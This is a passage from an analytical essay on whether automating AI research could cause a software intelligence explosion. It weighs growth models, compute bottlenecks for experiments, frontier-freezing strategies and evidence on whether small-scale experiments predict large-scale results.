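If σ equals 1, then F = K_res^γ·L^(1−γ), where γ is the weight on compute. Since L grows in proportion to A, F^λ grows as A^((1−γ)λ), so the condition becomes φ + (1−γ)λ > 1.

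If σ is above 1, labour can eventually do almost all the work, so F grows in proportion to A and the condition is φ + λ > 1.

### When efficiency multiplies both inputs

Davidson objected that A should multiply experiment compute as well. Leaving out human labour and the constant c, the equation becomes

dA/dt = θ·A^φ·F(A·K_res, A·K_inf)^λ

Whitfill and Wu's F has constant returns to scale, which means that multiplying both inputs by some number multiplies F by the same number. So F(A·K_res, A·K_inf) equals A·F(K_res, K_inf). The number of chips is fixed, so F(K_res, K_inf) is a constant, and

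dA/dt = constant × A^(φ+λ)

g = constant × A^(φ+λ−1)

The growth rate now rises with A whenever φ + λ exceeds 1, whatever the value of σ. Davidson's original comment gave the condition as φ > 0 because his formula left out the penalty for duplicated work, which is equivalent to setting λ = 1.

The table shows how much this matters when φ = 0.4, λ = 0.8 and γ = 0.5. Each percentage is the long-run change in the growth rate per doubling of A.

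| Elasticity | A multiplies AI labour only | A multiplies labour and experiments |
|---|---|---|
| σ below 1 | −34% | +15% |
| σ = 1 | −13% | +15% |
| σ above 1 | +15% | +15% |

With a 15% increase each time, every doubling of A takes 13% less time than the one before. If the first takes six months, the equation reaches infinite efficiency in just under four years, because the durations of the doublings add up to a finite total. No real algorithm can be infinitely efficient, so the result means only that progress would keep accelerating until something outside the equation stopped it.

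When φ is below 1, the condition φ + λ > 1 is equivalent to r > 1, where r = λ/(1−φ) is how many times efficiency doubles when research effort doubles once. If r is above 1, doubling effort more than doubles efficiency. This more than doubles the supply of both experiments and AI researchers, and the process repeats faster.

Whitfill accepted Davidson's correction, provided that the same algorithmic progress makes both research and inference compute more effective. He also noted that allowing for more efficient experiments lowers his and Wu's estimate of σ for raw compute from 2.58 to 0.89. At 0.89, labour and compute no longer look like substitutes. Davidson's argument therefore weakens one reason for expecting labour to replace compute, but it also makes it less important whether labour can do so.

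The parameter φ doesn't mean quite the same thing in the two equations. In Whitfill and Wu's original equation, it covers every way in which past progress affects the difficulty of research, except through the number of AI researchers. That includes reducing the compute each experiment needs. Once A multiplies K_res, F accounts for this reduction, so φ has to be lower to fit the same history. With σ = 1, it is lower by γλ. In the example, a φ of 0.4 estimated from raw compute becomes 0, and φ + λ falls from 1.2 to 0.8. Putting the old estimate into Davidson's condition would therefore count the compute savings twice.

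The correction still matters when inputs are complements. In that case, an explosion no longer implies that human researchers could have caused one alone, because a fixed human workforce would eventually hold back progress however little compute each experiment needed. But Davidson's condition is harder to meet than it first appears. Whitfill and Wu describe the evidence on whether φ + λ exceeds 1 as imperfect and mixed. Forethought is more optimistic and considers returns to research "comfortably good enough" for an explosion if σ is 1.

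### Separate efficiencies for experiments and AI labour

One commenter expected experiments to become cheaper more slowly than AI labour. Davidson agreed that the two might improve at different rates, and proposed separate measures of efficiency, A_exp for experiments and A_cog for AI labour:

dA_exp/dt = A_exp^φ_exp · F(A_exp·K_res, A_cog·K_inf)^λ

dA_cog/dt = A_cog^φ_cog · F(A_exp·K_res, A_cog·K_inf)^λ

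Both kinds of research draw on the same effort, F, but each has its own exponent for how quickly ideas get harder to find. Davidson again left out λ, which Whitfill put back. Whitfill and Wu's original model is roughly the case where A_exp is constant.

Whitfill worked out what happens when σ is below 1. With complementary inputs, F eventually grows only as fast as the slower input.

If AI labour improves more slowly, F grows in proportion to A_cog. The equation for labour becomes dA_cog/dt ∝ A_cog^(φ_cog+λ), and growth explodes if φ_cog + λ exceeds 1.

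If experiment efficiency grows more slowly than labour efficiency, F grows in proportion to A_exp, and experiment efficiency explodes if φ_exp + λ is above 1. Labour efficiency then explodes too, since it is growing faster. If φ_exp + λ is not above 1, labour efficiency can explode only if φ_cog is above 1, which Whitfill and Wu found implausible.

In Davidson's summary, an explosion requires both φ_cog + λ and φ_exp + λ to exceed 1, apart from that implausible case. The two efficiencies can grow at different rates, but each has to improve fast enough to meet its own condition.

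Suppose λ is 0.8, φ_cog is 0.4 and φ_exp is 0. Labour passes the test because λ + φ_cog is 1.2, but experiments fail because λ + φ_exp is 0.8. In the long run, A_cog doubles five times for every three doublings of A_exp. After those doublings, the company has 32 times as many AI researchers and 8 times as many experiments, so each researcher has a quarter as many experiments as before. Both efficiencies keep rising, but their growth rates fall towards zero.

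If σ is above 1, the faster-growing input determines F, and only one of the two sums has to exceed 1. So the elasticity matters only when the sum exceeds 1 for one kind of efficiency but not the other. Whitfill wrote that this had changed his view.

Another objection in the thread was that experiments mostly use compute for training, while AI labour mostly uses it for inference, so a saving in one may not carry over to the other. DeepSeek's multi-head latent attention, for example, mainly makes finished models more efficient to run. A better training procedure can reduce the compute needed for training without making a model of the same size any more efficient to run.

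The same commenter suggested that experiments might shift towards inference as researchers spend more effort on producing training data and less on testing model designs. To produce data, researchers run an existing model many times, so methods that reduce the compute needed for AI labour would also reduce the compute needed for those experiments.

That shift would have to be very large to close the gap. Suppose training becomes twice as efficient and inference eight times as efficient. If experiments use only training compute, the company can run twice as many. If half of their compute goes to inference, it can run 3.2 times as many, because training now accounts for most of the compute each experiment needs. Even with 80% going to inference, it can run only five times as many, while the number of AI researchers has risen eightfold.

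Another commenter in the thread thought that proportional savings were a better first approximation than no savings, at least if algorithms improve at small scales as well as large ones. That seems right, but it doesn't establish that experiments pass Davidson's test. No one in the thread estimated φ_exp, and an estimate based on training or inference alone could be misleading.

### Freezing the frontier

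Davidson's argument counts experiments at a fixed level of capability. If researchers need near-frontier experiments, the number they can run is E = x·K_res/K_tra, and algorithmic efficiency cancels out. Whitfill pointed this out in the thread but also suggested a way around it. Instead of training larger models, a company could "freeze the frontier" by keeping the capability of its best model constant. Davidson agreed that a company could do this "at least for a while", using less and less compute to train each model.

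Let A₀ be algorithmic efficiency and K₀ the compute of the frontier run when the company freezes. A later run of the same capability needs only K₀·A₀/A. If we use this for K_tra, the number of near-frontier experiments is

E = x·(A/A₀)·K_res/K₀

A no longer cancels, and doubling efficiency doubles the number of experiments.

Suppose a company has 1,000 units of compute for research and another 1,000 for its frontier training run. If efficiency triples and the company keeps the frontier model's capability fixed, the number of experiments it can run at 1% of the frontier run's compute rises from 100 to 300. The frontier run also needs 667 fewer units, and moving those to research raises the number of experiments to 500.

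The company gives up the better model it could have trained. Davidson therefore called the result an explosion in the efficiency of running AI, which a company could later turn into greater capability. It could use its much larger AI workforce to design better systems, or use its efficient algorithms in a far larger training run. If efficiency had risen a hundredfold during the freeze, even a run with the original 1,000 units would have 100 times the effective compute of the old frontier model. But the company would rely on methods it had tested only at the frozen level of capability.

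Whitfill and Wu's model starts with an AI that can fully replace human researchers, but a company that freezes earlier may be left with one that can't. Purely as an example, Whitfill sketched a case in which AI can do only a share s of research tasks and people do the rest. An explosion then requires φ + sλ > 1, so with φ = 0.4 and λ = 0.8, AI would have to do more than 75% of the tasks. If some essential tasks always require people, and nothing else can replace those tasks, they will eventually limit progress however many copies of the AI the company runs.

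### Getting more from each experiment

AI labour can also save compute by improving experiments. Forethought lists better designs, better ideas to test, smaller experiments and stopping early where possible. Suppose 80% of ideas fail, and a skilled observer can recognise a failure after a quarter of the run. Stopping those experiments early reduces the average compute per experiment to 40% of a full run, so the company can run 2.5 times as many with the same compute.

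Stopping experiments early saves research compute without making the frontier run more capable, so experiments don't have to grow to stay near the frontier. Companies can therefore run more near-frontier experiments, whereas the gain from a more efficient training algorithm cancels out. Learning more from small experiments has a similar effect, because it raises x. Whitfill and Wu treat x as fixed, which assumes that AI systems doing research are no better than people at extrapolating from small experiments. If they are better, near-frontier experiments may become more plentiful even without a freeze.

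These savings are limited, though. In the example, even perfect early detection of failures would only allow five times as many experiments, because spending on failed experiments can't fall below zero. Algorithmic efficiency has no obvious limit nearby, and Davidson's argument about acceleration depends on continued gains.

The AI researchers interviewed for Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* expected that experiment compute would probably remain a bottleneck even with abundant AI labour. They also thought AI could probably get significantly more insight from the same compute, and the overall estimate was that progress might be 2 to 20 times faster. Davidson considers a maximum speed below 10 times today's pace implausible, and one below 30 somewhat implausible, so much of the interview range is below his minimum. However, the interviews concern a particular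 scenario rather than the most that unlimited labour could achieve.

Davidson has other reasons to expect a high maximum. Estimates from manufacturing measure the effect of adding workers, but not the effect of making them smarter and faster, which could also happen with AI researchers. He cites a survey of only eight AI researchers, whose median guess was that progress would be six times faster if every researcher at a company were as good as its best one. He also argues that AI companies could improve their systems in several ways, including by building better software around existing models, and would choose whichever needed the least compute.

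A reader commenting on another copy of the Forethought essay questions how people calculate the ceilings. A company with today's chips but only one slow researcher could set its own compute and labour to 1 in the formula. With equal weights and ρ = −0.4, it would conclude that unlimited labour could make its progress only about six times faster. Real companies with the same chips and many more researchers surely exceed that limit. The ceiling depends on how scarce labour is at the start, so the same calculation can't be right for every company. Today's ceiling could still be low, since companies that already have many researchers might be close to it.

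Davidson, the leading advocate of the view that experiments will be plentiful, is more cautious in his forecast than in his central argument. He thinks ρ is most likely between −0.2 and 0, in which case compute bottlenecks could stop an explosion after it had gone on for some time. He gives a 10–40% chance that effective training compute could rise at least 100,000-fold in under a year without more hardware. That probability is well above what the manufacturing estimates imply, but still below 50%.

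## The case that efficiency gains are absorbed by larger experiments

Davidson's argument assumes that researchers can keep learning from experiments on models of a fixed capability. Sceptics reply that a company has to test ideas on models close in capability to the one it plans to build. Better algorithms make the planned model more capable, so the test models have to become more capable too, and running them uses up the compute that the algorithms saved. If so, even a very large improvement in algorithms might not let researchers run any additional useful experiments.

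### Measuring experiments against the frontier run

In the usual research equation, a given amount of research compute is worth the same whatever the company is building. Whitfill and Wu saw this as a possible flaw, because researchers working towards a larger frontier model probably need larger experiments. In a second version of their model they replaced research compute with the number of near-frontier experiments:

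E = x·K_res/K_tra

Here x is the gain from extrapolating from smaller runs. If researchers have to test every idea at full size, x is 1, and a company with 3,000 units of compute for research and a frontier run that takes 9,000 has enough for only a third of an experiment. If researchers can learn what they need from a run with a thousandth of the compute, x is 1,000, and the company can run 333 experiments at 9 units each.

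Algorithmic efficiency cancels out of E because it multiplies both kinds of compute:

E = x·(A·K_res)/(A·K_tra) = x·K_res/K_tra

If C is the effective compute of the frontier run, A·K_tra, then E = x·A·K_res/C. Better algorithms (higher A) therefore add experiments for a given C, but a more ambitious frontier model (higher C) reduces the number again. The table shows some of the company's options after efficiency triples, with research compute still at 3,000 units.

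| Frontier model | Effective compute (C) | Physical compute (K_tra) | Experiments at a thousandth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the gain | 9,000 | 9,000 | 333 |
| Same capability as before | 9,000 | 3,000 | 1,000 |
| Twice the effective compute | 18,000 | 6,000 | 500 |
| Three times | 27,000 | 9,000 | 333 |
| Nine times | 81,000 | 27,000 | 111 |

The effect of cheaper chips cancels out in the same way. If compute costs the same for research and training, E equals x times research spending divided by the cost of the frontier run. *The Systemic Environmental Risks of Artificial Intelligence* (Schön, Hoffmann and Becker, 2025) cites an estimate that the cost of training frontier models has grown by a factor of about 2.4 a year since 2016. At that rate, a company has to multiply its spending on experiments by about 80 in five years to run as many near-frontier experiments as it did at the start.

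This brings back the bottleneck that Davidson's correction had removed. If efficiency (A) cancels out of the number of experiments, it multiplies only labour. When σ is below 1, progress can then keep accelerating only if φ is above 1.

Suppose φ is 0.4, λ is 0.8 and ρ is −0.4, with equal weights on labour and experiments. Unlimited labour raises research effort 5.7-fold and the pace of progress fourfold. But each doubling of efficiency then cuts the growth rate by 34%, so after a tenfold gain progress is back at its original pace. Forethought quotes a similar claim by Epoch AI that an explosion would end after less than a tenfold gain if labour and compute were as complementary as labour and capital in American manufacturing. Davidson wasn't sure how Epoch AI reached that figure. The parameters above are one way to get close to it, although the values of φ and λ are only illustrative.

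### Why a company would enlarge the frontier run

The cancellation follows from arithmetic, but experiments stay scarce only if the company doesn't shrink its frontier run as methods improve. Epoch AI's performance effect is one reason to expect the company to keep the run large, because better algorithms make large runs more lucrative.

How much of an efficiency gain goes into larger runs depends on what extra capability is worth. Suppose a company's revenue from its frontier model depends only on the model's effective compute, and the company enlarges the training run until one more unit of compute earns no more than it costs. Suppose also that efficiency then triples while research compute stays the same.

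- If quadrupling effective compute doubles revenue, the most profitable run is three times as large as before, and near-frontier experiments fall from 333 to 111.
- If each doubling of effective compute adds the same amount of revenue, the most profitable run uses as much physical compute as before, and the company can still run 333 experiments.
- If revenue is approaching a maximum, and each doubling halves the remaining shortfall, the most profitable run shrinks by 42% and the company can run 577.

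Revenue doesn't have to grow very fast with capability for the frontier model to absorb all the compute saved. Experiments become more plentiful only if the payoff from greater capability is levelling off.

In *Efficiency Will Not Lead to Sustainable Reasoning AI*, Wiesner, O'Neill and colleagues (2025) argue that demand for computation won't level off for AI models that reason in many steps. They note that between 2010 and 2018, data centres increased their computation by 550% while using only about 6% more electricity, which they attribute to efficiency gains and to demand that slowed as each wave of services matured. Earlier language models also faced a limit, because developers were running out of good human text to train them on. But reasoning models can generate and check their own training data, and they do better with more computation per problem. Wiesner and colleagues conclude that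 even if software became 1,000 times more efficient, companies would probably put the gains into deeper reasoning and larger deployments.

That conclusion also assumes that customers or investors will pay enough for companies to keep scaling. Wiesner and colleagues say that performance improves with exponential increases in compute, so each further step costs several times as much as the last. Even if more compute always helps a little, the financial payoff could level off.

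Bain found that companies moved to newer models, which suggests that AI companies sell their products largely on capability. But Ramp's economists later found that cheap models were good enough for a lot of work. The benefit of a better model may therefore be levelling off for routine work, while customers with harder problems still pay for the best one.

Competition can keep frontier runs large even when the payoff to the industry as a whole is small. Suppose two rivals each have the resources in the example, 3,000 units for research and 9,000 for the frontier run, and both learn of the method that triples efficiency. If both keep their runs at 9,000 units, neither gains on the other. If one cuts its run to 3,000 units and moves the other 6,000 to research, it can run 3,000 near-frontier experiments, nine times as many as before. But its model will have a third of its rival's effective compute,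 and customers may leave before the research pays off. Both companies might therefore prefer smaller runs and more research, but neither can safely make the change first.

Wiesner and colleagues infer from companies' building plans that access to compute has become the main competitive constraint. Sam Altman of OpenAI has described a goal of adding a gigawatt of AI infrastructure every week, and Mark Zuckerberg has pledged hundreds of billions of dollars for AI infrastructure at Meta. These plans show that the companies want far more compute than they have. But they don't show how much of it will go to experiments, so they are better evidence that compute constrains competition than that frontier runs will absorb every saving.

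### Whether a company could choose otherwise

A company can choose not to make its models larger, as Whitfill and Davidson noted, and E then rises with efficiency. The technical constraint applies only to a company that wants a more capable model. Methods that work well on a small model may work badly on a large one, so a company planning a jump like the one from GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, to the much larger GPT-4 has to test its methods nearer the new scale or accept the risk that they fail there.

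Once AI systems do the research, some of the commercial reasons for larger training runs weaken. The company becomes an important user of its own model and can get more research done by running more copies of it, without a larger frontier run. The company may also care more about time. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* names two major obstacles to an explosion, the limited number of experiments a company can run in parallel and the months it can take to train each new generation. If a run takes three months and efficiency triples, the company can train an equally capable model in one month on the same chips. AI researchers that think much faster than people would have good reason to prefer the shorter run, which would also reduce the compute needed for near-frontier experiments.

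However, other reasons not to freeze the frontier get stronger. In arguing for a high ceiling on the pace of progress, Davidson expects smarter and faster researchers to be less limited by compute than a larger number of equally able ones. If he is right, the company gains a lot from making its AI researchers smarter, and training a more capable model is an obvious way to do that.

The choice also depends on how close the race is. A company with a long lead could stop enlarging its models for a year and concentrate on research, but one level with its rivals would lose customers if it did. Wiesner and colleagues propose caps on the energy or computation available for AI. If such a cap limited only the physical size of frontier runs, it would stop near-frontier experiments from needing more computation, but companies could still use every algorithmic gain to make their models more capable,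 so A would cancel. Better algorithms would add experiments only if companies limited the capability of their frontier models.

More efficient algorithms do not remove the experiment bottleneck as long as companies keep using the savings to pursue more capable models. Markets and rivalry give them strong reasons to do so today, but the automation of research could change both.

### Rebound in researchers' own work

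*Efficiency is Not Enough* (Wright, Igel and colleagues, 2023) describes the same temptation on a smaller scale. In its hypothetical example, a practitioner improves a model so that it trains in half the time and on one graphics processor (GPU) instead of two. The practitioner then trains for longer, uses more data, and searches a wider range of hyperparameters, the settings chosen before training begins. The project ends up using more energy than a limited search with the old model would have.

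Wright and colleagues offer this as a plausible example that many practitioners may recognise, but they don't measure how often it happens. The example also combines two responses with opposite effects on the experiment bottleneck. Suppose the old model took 20 GPU-hours to train and the practitioner would have tried 20 settings, using 400 GPU-hours in total. The new model takes 5 GPU-hours, but the practitioner trains it for twice as long and tries 60 settings, using 600. The rebound is 167%, so this is backfire, yet the practitioner runs three times as many experiments. Only the longer training is absorption by scale, since the wider search is the relief that Davidson expects.

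Some efficient methods also use experiment compute before they save any. Wright and colleagues list techniques that search through many model designs to find one that needs little compute to run, and others, such as distillation, that need a large model first. Both reduce the compute needed to serve customers but increase the compute needed for development. A company that adopts them may serve its customers with fewer chips and still have less compute left for testing ideas.

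*The Environmental Impacts of Language Model Training Keep Rising* (Morand, Névéol and Ligozat, 2025) estimates the energy used to train 234 models in Epoch AI's database. Chips became exponentially more efficient between 2013 and 2025, but models trained on more efficient chips tended to take more energy to train, because training runs grew faster than efficiency. Morand and colleagues call this consistent with a rebound effect, in which producers respond to efficiency by building larger models.

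Their evidence is a correlation between two quantities that both rose over time. The correlation would exist even if companies had enlarged their runs for unrelated reasons, such as investors' enthusiasm. Their measure of software efficiency, training compute per model parameter, also gets worse whenever a developer trains a model of the same size on more text, even when the developer does so to improve the model. It therefore can't separate inefficient software from a deliberate choice to train for longer.

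Most importantly, Morand and colleagues counted only final training runs, not the smaller runs that led up to them, which they say can account for at least half of a model's total footprint. K_tra rises steeply in their data, but to tell whether near-frontier experiments became scarcer, we would also need to know whether K_res kept up.

### Does the argument prove too much?

Davidson thinks the history of the field counts against the argument. In the Forethought essay, he says training runs have grown much faster than the world's total supply of AI compute over the past ten years, so the world can now run far fewer near-frontier experiments. If progress depended on those experiments, it should have slowed. He believes it didn't, so he concludes that the argument "proves too much".

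The objection is strong if the numbers are close to those Davidson suggests. If training runs grew fourfold a year and the world's AI compute grew two and a half times, then after ten years the world could run only about 1% as many near-frontier experiments as at the start. With ρ at −0.4 and equal weights, research effort would have fallen to about 5% of its starting level even if research labour had risen a hundredfold. Nobody has reported such a collapse. But Davidson gives no source for the growth of training runs relative to world compute, and Epoch AI calls its own estimate of algorithmic progress very uncertain, so a moderate slowdown could have gone unnoticed.

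It also matters whether we count experiments across the world or within a company. A company that once spent $1 million on a frontier run and $500,000 on experiments at a thousandth of that size could run 500 of them. If it now spends $100 million on the frontier run and $50 million on experiments, each experiment costs $100,000 and it can still run 500. The world's total of such experiments may have fallen sharply because few organisations can afford them, while researchers at the leading companies noticed no shortage. Progress would then slow only to the extent that it had depended on the organisations that were priced out. Whitfill and Wu can't determine what happened inside companies, because they lacked yearly figures and assumed a constant ratio of research to training compute.

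In a later discussion of the essay, Davidson guessed that the number of near-frontier experiments at leading companies had become only "a bit smaller", and that research labour had grown about tenfold after allowing for duplicated work and less able recruits. If "a bit smaller" means half, the same formula gives a 46% rise in research effort. More researchers could therefore have hidden the effect of scarcer experiments, so the historical objection is much weaker against the version of the argument about individual companies.

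But this defence undermines the claim that scarce experiments would bring progress to an early halt. If ideas get harder to find as algorithms improve, steady progress needs steadily growing effort. Suppose efficiency tripled every year for ten years, a gain of about 59,000-fold. A 46% rise in effort could have sustained that pace only if φ was about 0.97, which means that ideas hardly became harder to find. At that value, each doubling of efficiency cuts the growth rate by only about 2%. With unlimited AI labour, progress could then stay close to its maximum pace through any gain a company is likely to make, instead of stalling after a tenfold gain. Scarce experiments would still limit that maximum pace.

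Steady progress is easier to explain if raw compute counts as the research input. According to a summary of *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, compute grew at a rate of about 1.3, labour at 0.85 and efficiency at 1.1. If these are logarithmic rates per year, as the efficiency figure suggests, compute grew 3.7-fold a year, labour 2.3-fold and efficiency threefold. With two thirds of the weight on compute, research effort also roughly tripled each year, which is enough to keep progress steady even with strongly diminishing returns. But people who believe that frontier runs absorb the savings can't use this explanation, because in their view the extra compute made each experiment larger and didn't add to the number of useful ones.

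They could instead argue that some of the measured progress came from scaling. According to Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, cuts compute 10- to 50-fold at large scale, and some other advances also help mainly in large runs. Suppose a method cuts compute tenfold in a small run and fiftyfold in a large one. A company that already uses it will record a fivefold gain in efficiency by building a larger model, without discovering anything. Researchers could therefore have been making fewer discoveries each year while the growth of training runs kept the measured trend steady. φ could then be well below 0.97, and a company that stopped enlarging its biggest runs would lose the part of the gain that came from scaling.

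The record also fits a simpler explanation that favours Davidson. If the world's research compute fell to 1% of its former level relative to the frontier run, but researchers learned to extrapolate from experiments a hundred times smaller, then x rose a hundredfold and E didn't fall. Whitfill and Wu assume x is constant, so it doesn't affect their estimate of σ or the conditions for an explosion. A rising x would affect both.

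## Whether results from small experiments hold at large scale

Davidson and his critics disagree most about how small a useful experiment can be. The answer depends on whether the methods that work best in small tests still work best in frontier runs as frontier models grow.

### Parallel and non-parallel shifts

A scaling curve shows how a model's performance improves as developers use more compute to train it. In an essay on software progress, Epoch AI describes two ways a better method can change this curve. In a parallel shift, the method saves the same proportion of compute in runs of every size, so a researcher who measures a threefold saving on a small model can expect a threefold saving on a large one. In a non-parallel shift, the slope changes too. A scale-dependent innovation makes the curve steeper, so it saves proportionally more compute in larger runs.

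For example, one method might cut the compute needed by a factor of three at every scale. Another might save nothing at 10^18 FLOP (a FLOP is a single arithmetic operation), but the factor by which it cuts compute might double with every tenfold increase in compute.

| Compute of the run (FLOP) | Parallel method | Steeper method |
|---|---|---|
| 10^17 | 3× less compute | 2× more compute |
| 10^18 | 3× less | the same |
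| 10^20 | 3× less | 4× less |
| 10^24 | 3× less | 64× less |

A researcher who compares the methods only at 10^18 FLOP will keep the parallel one and drop the steeper one, even though the steeper one saves over twenty times as much compute at 10^24 FLOP.

The researcher could avoid this mistake without running a large experiment. In tests at 10^16, 10^17 and 10^18 FLOP, the steeper method would need four times as much compute as the old one, then twice as much, then the same amount. Together, the three tests use only 11% more compute than the largest one alone. Small tests fail when noise hides the trend, when the trend changes at a scale nobody has tried, or when a method has no effect until the model passes some threshold. The critics therefore need to show both that large runs gain more from new methods and that researchers can't identify those methods from small runs.

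### The LSTM–Transformer experiments

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to explain an earlier estimate that better algorithms had cut the compute needed to train language models 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023. They took a small modern Transformer with 3.6 million parameters (the numbers a network adjusts as it learns) and replaced its newer components with older ones, one at a time. None of the newer components cut compute by as much as fourfold, and most saved far less. The savings also didn't multiply. Multiplying the separate savings from four of the changes gives 3.4-fold, but reversing all four at once showed a combined saving of only 1.3-fold.

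They then trained Transformers and LSTMs of different sizes on the same collection of web text. The LSTM (long short-term memory network) is an older design that the Transformer replaced. The Transformers had between 1.6 and 29 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards. For each design, Gundlach and colleagues fitted the curve

L − 1.9 = B·C^(−a)

L is the loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text, and C is training compute. The 1.9 is the loss that even a perfect model would have, because text is partly unpredictable. B and a are fitted constants. The steepness of the curve depends on a, which was 0.093 for the modern Transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM.

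At equal loss, the LSTM's compute grows as the Transformer's compute to the power 0.093/0.067, or about 1.39. The Transformer's saving therefore grows as its compute to the power 0.39, or about 2.4 times for each tenfold increase in compute. This roughly fits the first version of the paper, where the saving was 6.3-fold at 10^15 FLOP and 26-fold at 3×10^16. A Transformer with older components had almost the same slope as the modern one, so most design changes since 2017 seem to be parallel shifts, which save about the same factor at every scale.

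Gundlach and colleagues extended the curves to about 2×10^23 FLOP, which they treat as the frontier in 2025, although the largest runs that year were much bigger. Including published estimates for methods they hadn't tested, they calculated a total compute saving of 21,400-fold over the LSTM. The switch from LSTMs to early Transformers contributed 846-fold, and a better way of dividing compute between model size and training text contributed a further factor of nearly 10. Together, these two innovations account for 91% of the total on a logarithmic scale. For 2012 to 2023, the total saving was 6,930-fold, or 2.23-fold a year. A revision of the paper lowers this to 3,360-fold, or about 2.1-fold a year.

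Even careful extrapolation from small experiments can go badly wrong. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues fitted scaling laws to small models of many sizes and advised developers to put most of their extra compute into larger models. In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues corrected this advice, finding that model size and training text should grow in equal proportion, a rule called Chinchilla scaling. Later researchers traced the earlier error partly to the small size of Kaplan's models. According to the formula in Gundlach and colleagues' paper, a developer who followed the old rule used about 1.2 times as much compute as necessary at 10^20 FLOP, but about 7 times as much at 10^23.

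### Extrapolating over five orders of magnitude

Epoch AI points out that the LSTM and Transformer experiments used at most 10^18 FLOP, and the LSTM runs used less than 10^17, so the result for 10^23 FLOP extrapolates over at least five orders of magnitude. Even the 26-fold saving seems to depend partly on a fitted curve, because an LSTM would need about 8×10^17 FLOP to match the Transformer in that comparison, more than any of the LSTM runs used.

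The extrapolation is very sensitive to the slopes. When Gundlach and colleagues increased and decreased the gap between the two slopes by 25%, holding the losses measured at 10^16 FLOP fixed, the estimated total saving for 2023 ranged from 485-fold to 35,860-fold. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* calls the evidence that past progress favoured large scales conclusive, which is too strong, at least for the size of the effect at the frontier. The experiments do give good evidence that the Transformer's advantage grows with scale over the range they cover.

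Imperfect tuning could also distort the comparison between LSTMs and Transformers. Researchers long believed that stochastic gradient descent, a simple training procedure, was far worse for Transformers than Adam, the standard one. Gundlach and colleagues used better settings and found a gap of less than twofold. Few people have tuned LSTMs at large scale, so better settings might also narrow the gap between LSTMs and Transformers.

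These doubts don't clearly support either side. Gundlach and colleagues ran their final experiments in three days on eight GPUs. If their extrapolation is right, those experiments were enough to identify the most important architectural advance of the period and estimate its value in runs a hundred thousand times larger. That would be a strong example of what Davidson expects small experiments to do. If the extrapolation is wrong, the critics are right to distrust small runs, but they also lose their main evidence that scale-dependent innovations produced most of the savings. However, Gundlach and colleagues knew in advance which design had won, whereas a company has to find the winner among hundreds of candidates.

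Scale dependence makes freezing the frontier less productive, even if small tests always pick the right method. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* uses the first version's figures to estimate how much of the saving came from larger runs. Between 2017 and 2025, efficiency rose 21,400-fold for runs that grew with the frontier, doubling about every 7 months. For runs that stayed at 10^18 FLOP, it rose only 155-fold, doubling about every 13 months. If research effort was the same in both cases, r is about half as large at fixed compute, so an estimate of 1.5 would drop below the threshold of 1. Nearly all of the 155-fold gain came from one invention, the Transformer.

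Epoch AI concludes that existing models of a software intelligence explosion overstate what research alone would achieve because they leave out this effect. But it also thinks the rate of past progress in those models is too low, which biases them the other way. Its best guess for that rate is tenfold a year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50 times.

Forethought leaves open the possibility that progress at fixed compute could be fast. Each scale may have its own useful methods, so a company that froze its compute at 10^32 FLOP might find many that nobody could have found at 10^27. If so, we can infer little from the record at 10^18 about progress at a much higher fixed level. Larger savings are also easier to notice. If nobody had invented the Transformer until 2026, even a badly built one would obviously have beaten an LSTM. Researchers working with large models may therefore learn as much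 from a few rough tests as researchers with small models learn from many careful ones.

### How much compute past innovations needed

In a guest essay for Epoch AI, Henry Josephson asks whether researchers could have found past innovations with small experiments. He calls an advance compute-independent if its benefits appear in small models and persist or grow at larger scales, and compute-dependent if they appear only with a lot of compute. His team tested several published advances on a version of GPT-2 with 165 million parameters. Three that he classifies as compute-independent together reduced training compute 3.5-fold. Multi-query attention, which reduces the memory a model needs, did not reduce training compute. Its inventors tested it in 2019 mostly on small models that had enough memory without it, and it became important only as models grew.

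Josephson credits compute-dependent advances with perhaps 99% of the total gain. This figure depends heavily on how he classifies the Transformer, because nearly all the compute-dependent advances he found were the Transformer and its derivatives. Yet Gundlach and colleagues measured a sixfold saving from the Transformer at only 10^15 FLOP, and by Josephson's definition, a benefit that appears in small models and grows with scale is compute-independent. Reclassifying the Transformer as compute-independent would move most of the historical gain into the category that small experiments can detect. His team also tested only one model size and relied on the literature for the rest of the classification.

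In reply to Davidson, Josephson accepts that companies can probably find compute-dependent methods without constant frontier-scale runs, since experiments on dozens or hundreds of advanced chips may give enough signal. But he notes that these experiments are small only compared with a frontier run and use far more compute than researchers had a few years ago.

In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) measured how much experiments have grown by adding up the compute for all the experiments in the papers that introduced 36 innovations used in pre-training Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. The experiments in the Transformer paper used about 4×10^19 FLOP. A quarter of the innovations needed a negligible amount of compute because they perform the same calculations more efficiently and don't require a full training run to check. Researchers could have developed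 about half of the innovations with only the compute that trained GPT-2, or with only eight Nvidia H100 chips.

Among innovations that used significant compute, the amount grew 2.5-fold a year (95% confidence interval 1.9 to 3.4). Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that frontier training runs grew 4.2-fold a year. If both figures are right, the compute behind a typical innovation shrank by about 40% a year as a share of the frontier run. On a logarithmic scale, it grew about 65% as fast as the frontier run. This doesn't fit either side's simplest assumption, that experiments stayed the same size or that they kept pace with the frontier.

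The true requirement could be lower or higher. Researchers may have used more compute only because they had more, and Barnett thinks they would run smaller experiments and stop them earlier if compute were scarce. However, his totals leave out failed experiments and much of the later work to confirm that a method holds up at large scale, which the critics expect to take a lot of compute. He also had no data on unpublished innovations from closed companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic.

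The five researchers Forethought interviewed in March 2024 said that small experiments were already standard practice. Companies fix most bugs at small scale before starting a large run, and small experiments are often limited mainly by the time it takes to write the code. Abundant AI labour would therefore increase the number of small experiments more than the number of large ones. One researcher warned that the extra experiments would have limited value if their results didn't hold at large scale, but thought companies could reduce this problem by choosing the smallest scale that is still informative.

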